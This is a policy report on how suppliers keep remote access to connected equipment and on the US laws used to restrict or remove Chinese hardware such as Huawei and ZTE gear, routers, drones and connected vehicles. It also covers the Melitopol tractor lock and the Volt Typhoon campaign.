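# Chinese hardware in US critical infrastructure, the laws to remove it, and what they mean for tracking exported US chips

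## How a supplier can reach equipment after selling it

Connected equipment is any device that can exchange data over a network, with its maker or anyone else, after installation. Since 2018 the United States has barred, restricted or ordered the removal of a growing range of Chinese technology, most of it connected equipment. The main cases concern network gear from Huawei and ZTE, cellular modules inside other companies' products, solar inverters and port cranes. The case over the app TikTok involved no hardware but raised the same worry about foreign control. US officials argue that the makers, or the Chinese state acting through them, could use these products to spy on Americans or could shut the products down. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, keeps the best-known register of such products, the Covered List. The US government has also been weighing proposals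 to track exported US AI chips or disable them remotely, which would give it similar access to equipment that foreigners own. Both policies are based on the fact that makers often keep access to modern devices after selling them.

A supplier's access to equipment it has sold begins with firmware, the software stored in a device's own memory that runs its hardware. The maker writes the firmware and usually keeps the source code private, so the buyer of a router or a tractor has to take the code on trust. Makers fix bugs in firmware by sending new versions over the network. In a typical remote update, the device contacts the maker's server, downloads a package, checks a cryptographic signature to confirm where the package came from, overwrites the old firmware and restarts. The signature stops outsiders from installing their own code, but whoever holds the signing key can change anything the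 firmware controls. A device that passed inspection may therefore behave differently after an update.

Many makers also keep a maintenance connection, which technicians use to read fault codes and adjust settings. John Deere, the US maker of farm machinery, publicly describes its own. Its service gives owners and dealers diagnostic codes and software updates (John Deere, 2025), and the combine harvesters it has announced can exchange data with the company's Operations Center in real time, by satellite where mobile coverage is poor (John Deere, 2026).

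If a device uses its owner's network, its traffic passes through the owner's router and firewall, where the owner can inspect or block it. A built-in cellular modem, which manufacturers usually buy as a ready-made part called a cellular module, bypasses these by connecting directly to a mobile network. *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (Montgomery and Burnham, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that the module's maker keeps its own remote access to send updates. The company whose name is on the machine and the company that made the module may therefore both be able to reach it. The buyer may know about only the first, as congressional investigators said had happened with modems on some Chinese-made port cranes.

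### Five separate powers

A supplier may have any of five powers over equipment it has sold, and can have some without the others, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

Collecting data means reading what a device measures or carries, such as soil moisture from a tractor or traffic from a router. Tracking location is narrower, but it can be useful even when the device's other data are not, because a GPS receiver or the nearest mobile mast reveals where the machine is. Both need only an outgoing connection, and the owner usually won't notice. Changing how a device works also requires the ability to install firmware or rewrite settings, and such changes range from bug fixes to sabotage. Shutting a device down is the most extreme change. It is a separate category because the harm is immediate and because makers often build a dedicated function for it, which newspapers call a "kill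 switch".

A supplier can withhold parts or updates without any connection to the equipment. John Deere did this after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It suspended shipments to Russia and later declined to renew its dealership contracts there, citing business challenges. Machines already in Russian fields kept running but lost the manufacturer's support.

A measure against one of the supplier's powers can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. An owner who blocks a device's outgoing traffic stops the data collection but also cuts off the updates that keep the device secure.

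### The tractors from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that some of the machines were tracked by their GPS equipment for more than 700 miles to a village in Chechnya. There the thieves found they could not start the combine harvesters, which had been locked remotely.

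Who sent the command is less certain than most retellings suggest. CNN's only source, an unnamed contact in Melitopol, did not say. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealership. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), an article in the security publication CSO, credited "unidentified Ukrainians" in one place and the dealer in another, while Montgomery and Burnham write that John Deere did it, using the machines' cellular modules. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, questioned the major manufacturers but had no answer by press time. The lock itself has some corroboration. The German broadcaster DW reported that Väderstad, a Swedish maker whose machinery was also stolen, had commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working. Most likely, someone in Deere's dealer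 network used a remote-lock feature that Deere had built.

This case clearly involved two of the five powers, location tracking and shutdown. CNN's contact said that, despite the shutdown, the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts and had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the protection.

Anyone with the authority to send the lock command can use it against a lawful owner as well as a thief, so a function sold as theft protection can also shut down legitimately owned equipment. Most people took the story as good news, which it was for the dealer, but the writer Cory Doctorow raised this objection on his blog, Pluralistic. He also argued that Deere's weak security put the tool within reach of moderately skilled hackers. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, was calmer when CSO asked him about it. He said that owners want to recover stolen vehicles,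 and that attackers could do serious damage only by first breaking into one of the big manufacturers. That is some reassurance about independent hackers, but much less about the manufacturer, which has no need to break in, or about a government that can give the manufacturer orders.

### Backdoors, flaws and maintenance links

Deere's machines keep a maintenance link to the company, which is documented for customers. A backdoor is a deliberate way into a device that its maker has not told the owner about. A vulnerability is an accidental flaw, such as a programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a firewall's memory and take control of it. An intruder can often do much the same damage through any of the three.

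They are also hard for outsiders to tell apart. An engineer can find a hidden account or an unlisted radio in a device, but taking the device apart will rarely show whether somebody put it there to spy, left it in after factory testing or forgot to mention it in the manual. A maker that wanted deniable access might do best to leave a known bug unfixed.

Engineers can test a supplier's capability, meaning what it could do with its equipment, but they have to infer its intent from its conduct, the law, or the interests of whoever has power over it. Montgomery and Burnham, who want to reverse the spread of Chinese modules in the United States, concede that the risks are "so far, hypothetical". They identify a capability but no incident in which it was used. Capability can still be a sensible basis for policy, because infrastructure stays in place for decades and a government's intentions can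 change quickly. But a policy based on capability alone would also rule out Deere's tractors, so the argument against Chinese suppliers in particular has to rest on something about China.

### What Chinese law requires

Much of that argument starts from Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), which obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require such help, and Article 10 directs them to work both at home and abroad. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The statute also sets limits, requiring the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests (Article 8) and giving people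 and organisations a right to report abuses (Article 27).

US officials read the duty broadly. *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a fact sheet from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes "affirmative" legal responsibilities to give Chinese agencies access or to collaborate with them. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended. Mike Pence, then US vice-president, went further at the Munich Security Conference in February 2019. He claimed that Chinese law requires Huawei and other telecom companies to give Beijing's security apparatus any data that touches their networks or equipment.

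Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese official, spoke directly after Pence and replied that Chinese law "does not require companies to install a back door", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US trade barbs over Huawei and South China Sea at Munich*. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said China "has not asked and will not ask" companies to install backdoors to gather data held in other countries. He added that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others have similar laws on helping intelligence services (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019*, 2019). China has since proposed an international data security initiative under which technology suppliers should not set up backdoors, according to a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project.

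The text of the intelligence law supports China on the narrow point, since it never mentions backdoors. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that makes the same argument. Most of the lawyers quoted in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) were unpersuaded. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it leaves out how far Huawei must cooperate once the agencies ask, and the law does not define cooperation. Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, thought a company that refused the state would face consequences whatever any law said. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, except by leaving China, and a partner at a Chinese firm said there was no way to challenge one in court.

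That lack of recourse seems a better answer to Geng's comparison than the duty to help, since many states impose such a duty. Yang notes that Microsoft won an appeal against the US Justice Department over data it stored in Dublin. But the United States then passed a law compelling companies to hand over data stored overseas, so the contrast is weaker than the ruling alone suggests.

China's domestic encryption policy also makes its denials less credible. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Beijing requires companies to maintain backdoors or key escrow, which keeps decryption keys available to the state, so that the government can access data for policing and intelligence. This does not establish that exported cranes or routers contain anything similar.

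A less well-known rule may matter more for equipment. According to NCSC's summary, since 2021 all companies with business interests in China have had to report vulnerabilities they discover in their systems or software to the Chinese authorities, and may not publish them or share them overseas until the authorities have completed an assessment. During that time, the state knows of a flaw that the device's owners do not. NCSC warns that the state may exploit the flaw while the assessment is under way, but cites no instance of this. The state would not need a planted backdoor, because an accidental flaw would work as well until it was patched. The rule also covers US companies with interests in China, so choosing an American brand does not by itself avoid the risk.

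### Volt Typhoon

Laws bear on what Beijing could demand of a supplier, but the most direct public evidence of what it might want comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI. It reports that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and Guam, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

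The group's behaviour there was unusual for spies. It copied password databases, sometimes repeatedly from the same victim, collected diagrams of control equipment, and otherwise did very little. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving between servers and reached one next to the control systems, where they may have obtained saved connection profiles for treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt such systems, and feared it would do so in a crisis or war. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with only medium confidence (Bamber and Shelley 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

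The Volt Typhoon hackers, as publicly described, did not depend on Chinese-made equipment. CISA reports that they commonly got in through flaws in networking appliances from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco, all US companies, and then relied on stolen administrator passwords and tools already present in the victim's network. To hide their location, they relayed their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. The vast majority of these were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The manufacturers had ended support because the models were old, with no hostile purpose, but this still left the owners exposed. The FBI, which had neither made nor bought the routers, then remotely deleted the malware from hundreds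 of them under a court order and notified the owners afterwards.

Volt Typhoon has since rebuilt its relay network. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes findings about the new network from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the US telecom company Lumen, which has notified hundreds of victims. The group can assemble a fresh chain of compromised devices in under two minutes, and its sessions average about four hours. It has abused more than 27 classes of device. The brands are again mostly American or otherwise non-Chinese, but they include TP-Link, a router maker founded in China.

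Removing every Chinese-made device from these networks would therefore not have kept Volt Typhoon out. Supporters of the restrictions can answer that the campaign indicates what Beijing would do with easier access, and that its hackers would not need to find a flaw if they could use a supplier's own signed update. That is a reasonable inference about the Chinese state's motives, but the campaign is weaker evidence about Chinese suppliers, since none of these accounts describes a manufacturer opening its equipment to the group.

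## The US laws that restrict Chinese equipment

Congress and successive presidents have created separate powers to restrict Chinese equipment and given them to different agencies. There is no general ban, so a product can be restricted under one power but not the others. For example, a shop can lawfully use a Chinese security camera that a federal agency may not buy for its own building. The powers range in severity from limits on how the government spends its own money to requirements that private owners remove working equipment.

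### Barring federal purchases

Congress has put most of its purchasing bans in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA covers all telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covers equipment from the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua only when it is used for public safety, guarding government buildings, monitoring critical infrastructure or other national security purposes.

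Since August 2019, Section 889 has barred federal agencies from buying anything that relies on these products as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such products themselves, even in work unrelated to the government. A furniture supplier with a Huawei router in its office may have to replace it or give up its federal customers. The section exempts equipment that cannot route user data or make it visible, so Congress was already restricting equipment partly by what it could do. Section 889 does not affect companies that don't seek federal contracts, grants or loans.

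The Pentagon's 1260H list mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy. Section 1260H of the 2021 NDAA requires the department to name "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The January 2025 list included Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries. A listing does not stop a company from importing its products or selling them to private customers. Section 805 of the 2024 NDAA has barred the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and will bar it from buying their products through intermediaries from 30 June 2027. Even then, the Pentagon may buy another company's product that contains their components. For a company that never sold to the US military, the damage probably comes from nervous customers and investors.

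### How a product gets onto the Covered List

The Covered List affects private buyers too. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to publish the list. The FCC can add an entry only on the basis of a decision by an interagency body with national security expertise, a national security agency, the Commerce Department under its transaction powers, or Congress through Section 889.

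On 20 March 2026, an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination on foreign-made routers. Three days later, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau published the new entry listing them. The FCC (2026) concluded in its notice that the law required it to list the routers. The bureau confirmed that the determination was the kind the law describes, but did not reassess the evidence in it.

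When an entry covers a category of product, it applies only to equipment that can route or inspect user data, could let someone disrupt a network remotely, or poses an unacceptable risk in some other way. The last criterion is so broad that the test probably excludes very little. Nobody has to show that a supplier has misused its access.

The FCC has much more freedom to decide what a listing does. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required it to stop approving listed equipment, and the agency has since extended the restrictions through its own rules. In July 2026, for instance, the commissioners voted to bar devices containing key hardware from listed companies, as CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported.

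### New, approved and installed devices

Most devices that emit radio waves need an equipment authorization from the FCC before anyone can import or sell them in the US. The system exists mainly to prevent radio interference, but rules that the FCC adopted in 2022 added a security check. Applicants must attest that their product is not on the Covered List. A new model on the list cannot get an authorization, so no one can legally import or sell it in the US.

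The 2022 rules did not apply to models that were already authorized, so a company barred from introducing new cameras could keep selling older ones with the same remote access. The FCC closed part of this gap in October 2025, when it created a procedure for blocking further imports and marketing of authorized models. On 26 June 2026, it announced an import ban on more equipment from the manufacturers it had restricted in 2022 (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026). The ban extends to older Huawei and ZTE models (Deng, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover*, 2026).

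The October 2025 procedure explicitly allows owners to keep using devices they already have. This spares households and businesses the cost of replacement, but it also leaves the installed devices in place, along with their makers' access to them.

It also creates a problem with updates. Under FCC rules, a change to a device's software can count as a modification, and the 2025 order barred modifications to covered equipment. Strict enforcement would have stopped manufacturers from fixing security flaws in products that Americans were still using. The FCC therefore issued waivers for software and firmware updates that protect consumers. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a draft published on 1 July, proposed making the waivers permanent. Manufacturers may therefore keep updating their old products even if the government considers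 their new ones an unacceptable risk. This is probably the right choice, since unpatched devices are easy to attack, but it leaves the supplier's remote access in place.

An import ban on approved models is harder on distributors and installers than a ban on new ones, because they have already built product ranges and contracts around the approved models. The manufacturers have had one clear success in court. The US subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua appealed against the FCC's 2022 rules, which cover their equipment when customers use it for purposes such as the surveillance of critical infrastructure. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure as "unjustifiably broad" but left the ban in place. The definition had included anything "connected to" critical infrastructure, and the FCC dropped those words in its July 2026 draft.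 The ruling reduced how much Hikvision equipment the ban covers but did not change the government's judgment that the equipment is dangerous.

In the same draft, the FCC asked for comments on whether to put time limits on equipment authorizations and whether to require manufacturers to disclose the origin of their hardware and software. Time limits would matter most, because the FCC could then remove a product from sale by declining to renew its authorization, without a separate import ban.

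### From named companies to whole categories

Until December 2025, the Covered List identified equipment and services by the company that produced or provided them. The first five companies, listed in 2021, were Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Later additions included the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the US subsidiaries of several Chinese telecoms operators.

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. This went further than the 2025 NDAA, in which Congress gave security agencies one year to review equipment from DJI, the world's largest drone maker, and its Chinese rival Autel, and required the FCC to list that equipment if they missed the deadline. As the deadline arrived, the executive branch issued a determination that covered drones from every foreign country. The FCC added consumer routers on 23 March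 2026. On 28 July it added what it calls "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries.

The meaning of "foreign-produced" varies across these entries. For routers, production includes any major stage of making the device, including design, development, manufacturing and assembly. A router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam is therefore foreign, and on a plain reading, so is one designed in Taiwan and assembled in Texas. For robots and inverters, the FCC borrowed the test in the Buy American rules for federal purchasing, according to Foley & Lardner's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotics Devices to Covered List*. Under that test, a product is generally foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up a large enough share of its total component cost, currently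 more than 65%. A robot assembled in Ohio mainly from Japanese parts could therefore count as foreign.

Neither definition mentions China. The router determination applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so it covers companies from allied countries and American companies that manufacture abroad. The exemptions listed in an FCC (2026) notice of 21 August include routers from Nokia of Finland, Sagemcom of France, Humax of South Korea and several Taiwanese manufacturers. Netgear, Amazon's eero and SpaceX's Starlink also needed exemptions.

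The determination gives an economic reason and a security reason for going so far. The economic reason comes from the president's 2025 National Security Strategy, which holds that the country should never depend on an outside power for core components. By that reasoning, relying on an ally's factory is also a problem, though a smaller one. The security reason is that hackers have used foreign-made routers against American targets, and the determination cites the Chinese campaigns Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

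A ban on new router models does not fit the security evidence well. The routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked may well have been made abroad, but their main weakness was age, and the ban does not remove old routers. If it makes replacements scarcer or more expensive, people may keep old routers longer. The FCC also made the evidence sound firmer than it was. The determination warns of "potential built-in backdoors", but the FCC's notice quotes the passage as saying "a built-in backdoor", without the word "potential".

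A better argument for covering whole categories is that a list of companies invites evasion. A manufacturer can sell through a new subsidiary or under another firm's name, and the FCC's draft discusses rebranding and partial manufacturing as ways around the rules. Place of production is harder to disguise than ownership. But a rule against production in China would have addressed that concern without restricting products made in allied countries.

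### Conditional approval

A product in a banned category can still reach the US market through conditional approval. Its manufacturer can ask the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, or the Department of Homeland Security to find that the product does not pose an unacceptable risk. Only the Defense Department can decide for robots. If the department agrees, it tells the FCC, which must then exempt the product from the Covered List, and the manufacturer can apply for an ordinary equipment authorization.

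Applicants for router approvals must disclose every owner of 5% or more of the company, the nationality of directors and senior executives, and any foreign government influence over the business. They must also list the router's components and their countries of origin, and say where the firmware comes from and who is responsible for updates. These disclosures are central to the concern about remote access, but the guidance does not require applicants to submit the results of any security test.

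It does ask applicants to justify making the router abroad and to submit a detailed, time-bound plan for moving production to the United States, with planned investment and quarterly progress reports. Approvals last up to 18 months, and applicants have no right of appeal. The terms for drone makers differ slightly. The approval that the FCC (2026) announced in June 2026 for a drone from Innovation First International was due to expire at the end of the year. In July, the Defense Department decided that drone approvals would have no end date as long as the maker keeps to its plan for US production and the product passes updated vetting. A maker that falls behind on that plan can therefore lose its exemption even if the security of its drones has not changed.

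By 21 August 2026 the Defense Department had exempted routers from 19 companies, not including TP-Link. The first approvals, on 14 April, went to Adtran and Netgear. Some drone makers also had approvals, but DJI did not. The drone entry had also gained general exemptions for toys, products that meet the Buy American test and models on a list the Pentagon had already vetted.

In practice, the category listings work more like a licensing system than a ban. Companies from friendly countries can get approval if they disclose enough and promise to invest, while Chinese companies mostly cannot or do not. This may produce roughly the market the US government wants, but it requires an allied manufacturer to promise the Pentagon where it will build its next factory, even when no one has alleged a problem with its product.

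### Prohibiting transactions

In May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology, and Executive Order 13873 gave the Commerce Department a broader power to prohibit transactions or attach conditions to them. Transactions include importing, selling, installing or using a product. Commerce can act only if a foreign adversary, a legal category that includes China and Russia, owns or controls the supplier, can give it orders, or has legal jurisdiction over it. It must also find an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

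This power depends on who controls the supplier, whereas the newer Covered List entries depend on where the equipment is made. It covers a Chinese-owned factory in Mexico but not a Finnish factory. It can also cover a Western company's subsidiary in China, because the subsidiary has to obey Chinese law. It therefore fits the concern about China's intelligence law better than a rule against all foreign routers does.

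Commerce issued its first full prohibition under these rules in June 2024, against Kaspersky. The company had to stop new US sales that July and stop sending updates at the end of September. Customers could keep the software, but antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. The government cut the supplier's connection to products that people already owned, which the FCC has avoided doing with drones and routers.

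In January 2025 Commerce applied the same power to a whole industry. Its connected-vehicle rule bars Chinese and Russian software in passenger vehicles for automated driving and for the systems that connect a car to outside networks, starting with model year 2027. The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States even if it builds them there. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, the rule effectively shut out most Chinese carmakers. The government's stated concern was that sensitive data about drivers could reach China.

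### The vehicle ban before Congress

A later administration could repeal that rule, and supporters of a ban have reason to worry about the current one because President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build in the United States. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would write the restriction into statute. Its sponsors announced a deal between House and Senate negotiators in early December 2026. The bill would prohibit the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and its limits would apply to vehicles and software from 2027 and to hardware from 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review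 Possible* (2026).

*Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l'interdiction* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the bill would also cap Chinese ownership at 20% and lower the cap to 15% in 2030. A cap that low could affect carmakers that few people think of as Chinese. The state-owned Chinese carmaker BAIC and the chairman of Geely, another Chinese carmaker, have each held almost 10% of Mercedes-Benz, so the effect on the German carmaker would depend largely on whether the law adds such stakes together.

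The main objection in the Senate was that the bill was too broad. The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version on 22 July (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026), but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would need substantial revision before it could become law (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026). General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the bill, which would protect them from some of their cheapest competitors. The sponsors' own statements in December dealt mostly with jobs, subsidies and unfair competition. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices", but data collection alone would hardly explain a ban this broad, since the 2025 rule already excludes most of the relevant technology.

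On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 NDAA. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes the vehicle ban, which would last until at least 2042 and could be extended by the Commerce Department on national security grounds. The same bill would require companies to track their AI chips to combat smuggling. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House had scheduled a separate vote on the ban for 9 December, under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

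### Forced sales and removal

The two harshest powers go beyond restricting what people may buy. One is to make a foreign owner sell its US business or lose access to the American market, as Congress did to TikTok's Chinese owner in a 2024 law. The other is to require the removal of installed equipment. The FCC has required carriers that receive certain federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, and it repays smaller carriers for some of the cost.

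The table orders the powers roughly by how much they require of companies and existing owners of the equipment. A less strict power can still affect far more products, as the router listing does.

| Power | Legal basis | What it reaches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring federal purchases | Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA; for the Pentagon, the 1260H list together with Section 805 of the 2024 NDAA | Federal purchases, grants and loans, and contractors' own use of the equipment; the 1260H list affects only Pentagon purchases | Huawei network equipment (Section 889); CATL (1260H) |
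| Refusing approval to new models | Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019; Secure Equipment Act of 2021 | New models, but not models already approved or devices already installed | Foreign-made routers, March 2026 |
| Stopping imports of approved models | FCC rules of October 2025 | Further imports and marketing, but not continued use | Older Huawei and ZTE models, June 2026 |
| Prohibiting transactions | Executive Order 13873 and Commerce Department rules | Imports, sales, updates or use, if a foreign adversary controls the supplier or has jurisdiction over it | Kaspersky software, 2024; connected vehicles, 2025 |
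| Forcing a sale | 2024 law on apps under foreign adversary control | Ownership of a business | TikTok |
| Ordering removal | Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act and FCC rules | Equipment already installed in subsidised carriers' networks | Huawei and ZTE |

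## Huawei and ZTE: removing equipment already installed

The federal programme for removing working equipment from private networks covers only products from Huawei and ZTE. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the former Chinese military officer Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1988, and a group of state-owned enterprises linked to China's aerospace ministry founded ZTE in 1985. Between them, the two companies sell almost everything a mobile operator needs, including the radios and antennas on towers, the routers and microwave links behind them, the boxes in customers' homes, and the network core, which checks who each subscriber is and directs calls and data.

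The biggest US carriers bought little Huawei or ZTE equipment, partly because federal officials discouraged them. In 2010, while Sprint was weighing bids from both companies, the commerce secretary called its chief executive to raise security concerns, and Sprint chose other suppliers. Small rural carriers had fewer options. A carrier with a few hundred towers in a sparsely populated area has few customers to pay for each one, and Western manufacturers showed little interest in such small orders. Huawei offered lower prices and attentive engineers. Many of its customers received federal subsidies for serving remote areas, which helped pay for the equipment even though US intelligence agencies distrusted it.

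The owners now removing equipment include a carrier with many sites on tribal land, as well as a school district, Northern Michigan University, and Gogo, which provides internet access on business aircraft.

### The 2012 House report and the criminal cases

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee published the results of a year-long investigation into Huawei and ZTE. The committee concluded that the companies could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence, advised the government to keep their equipment out of its systems, and urged private carriers to buy from other vendors. Much of the public case concerned what the companies would not tell investigators. The committee complained that Huawei had not properly explained its dealings with the Chinese government or the role of the Communist Party committee inside the company. The investigation did not try to test particular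 products for flaws, and some of the evidence was put in a classified annex.

Both companies and Chinese officials rejected the findings within two days (Burt, 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). Reuters reported the same month that a separate White House review had found no clear evidence that Huawei was spying for China, but had found its equipment risky because hackers could exploit its flaws. Huawei has kept to the same defence since. Ren told foreign journalists in January 2019 that no government had ever asked the company for improper access and that he would refuse if one did.

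US prosecutors have brought serious cases against both companies, but over other conduct. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping US-made equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred it from buying US parts. Without those parts, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It recovered only after the Trump administration lifted the ban in exchange for another $1 billion and a new board.

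The Justice Department unsealed two indictments against Huawei in January 2019. One accused it of misleading banks about its business in Iran, and the other of stealing technology from a robot that T-Mobile used to test phones. Prosecutors added racketeering charges in 2020 and alleged that Huawei had stolen trade secrets from six US companies. Huawei pleaded not guilty. Its chief financial officer, Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou, admitted in 2021 to making untrue statements to a bank about the Iranian business, in a deal that ended her own prosecution.

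None of these charges involves spying on Huawei's customers for China. They do bear on the company's honesty, because a firm whose senior executive misled a bank about Iran is harder to believe when it promises to defy Beijing. But a dispute about a phone-testing robot doesn't show whether a carrier's Huawei radios are leaking data.

### Evidence of spying through the equipment

Allegations about the equipment itself have come mostly from news reports citing officials. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found hidden access points in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone confirmed there had been flaws but described the main one as a diagnostic function that Huawei had failed to remove after development, with no sign that anyone had misused it. In 2020, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that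 operators must provide for police wiretaps. Huawei denied the claim, and the officials published no technical details.

In 2021 Bloomberg reported a more serious allegation from former security officials, that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian carrier's network in 2012. The code supposedly recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. If the account is true, the attack that critics fear most, a malicious update from the supplier, has already happened. The officials believed that Chinese intelligence had recruited or placed people among Huawei's technicians, so the company's management may not have known. Huawei rejected the account. Nobody has published the code, so outside engineers cannot check the claim.

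The main worry in the United States has been the equipment's location. Several rural carriers serve the plains around nuclear missile fields, and the FCC warned Congress that Huawei equipment could capture sensitive information from bases and silos, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*. CNN reported in 2022 that the FBI had concluded such equipment could intercept and disrupt restricted military communications, but it could not establish whether the equipment had ever done so. Huawei denied that its products could operate on the military's frequencies.

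The public record therefore contains a plausible capability and one detailed allegation that outsiders cannot verify, but no proof. Secret evidence may be stronger, and officials in several countries have acted as if it is. The worst known Chinese breach of US telecoms was the Salt Typhoon campaign, which became public in 2024 and reached AT&T and Verizon. No public account attributes it to Huawei equipment.

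### Who has to remove what

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 became law on 12 March 2020. Besides the Covered List, it created a fund for replacing listed equipment, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). The Act also bars carriers from spending federal telecoms subsidies on listed equipment. FCC rules then required carriers that receive those subsidies to remove the Huawei and ZTE equipment they already had. A company that takes neither subsidies nor reimbursement can legally keep using such equipment.

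The U.S. Code's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* limits repayment to providers with 10 million or fewer customers, and the FCC gives priority to those with 2 million or fewer. Under this program, usually called Rip and Replace, the carrier removes the old equipment, installs a comparable replacement and has the old equipment destroyed. It submits invoices, and reviewers decide whether each cost was reasonable, partly by comparing it with a published price catalog.

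A carrier has one year from receiving its first payment to finish the work. The FCC can extend the deadline by up to six months at a time if the delay is not the carrier's fault. After finishing, the carrier must certify the work, submit its remaining claims within 120 days and admit inspectors, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). It must keep its receipts for at least ten years.

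Penalties for breaking the rules have been small so far. A Utah provider admitted that it could not confirm its old equipment had been properly destroyed and paid $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites.

### The money and the work

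Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020 to reimburse carriers for removing the equipment, close to an early FCC estimate of the cost. The FCC later approved estimates totaling $4.98 billion. When it accepted applications in July 2022, it could offer each of the smaller carriers only 39.5% of its approved costs.

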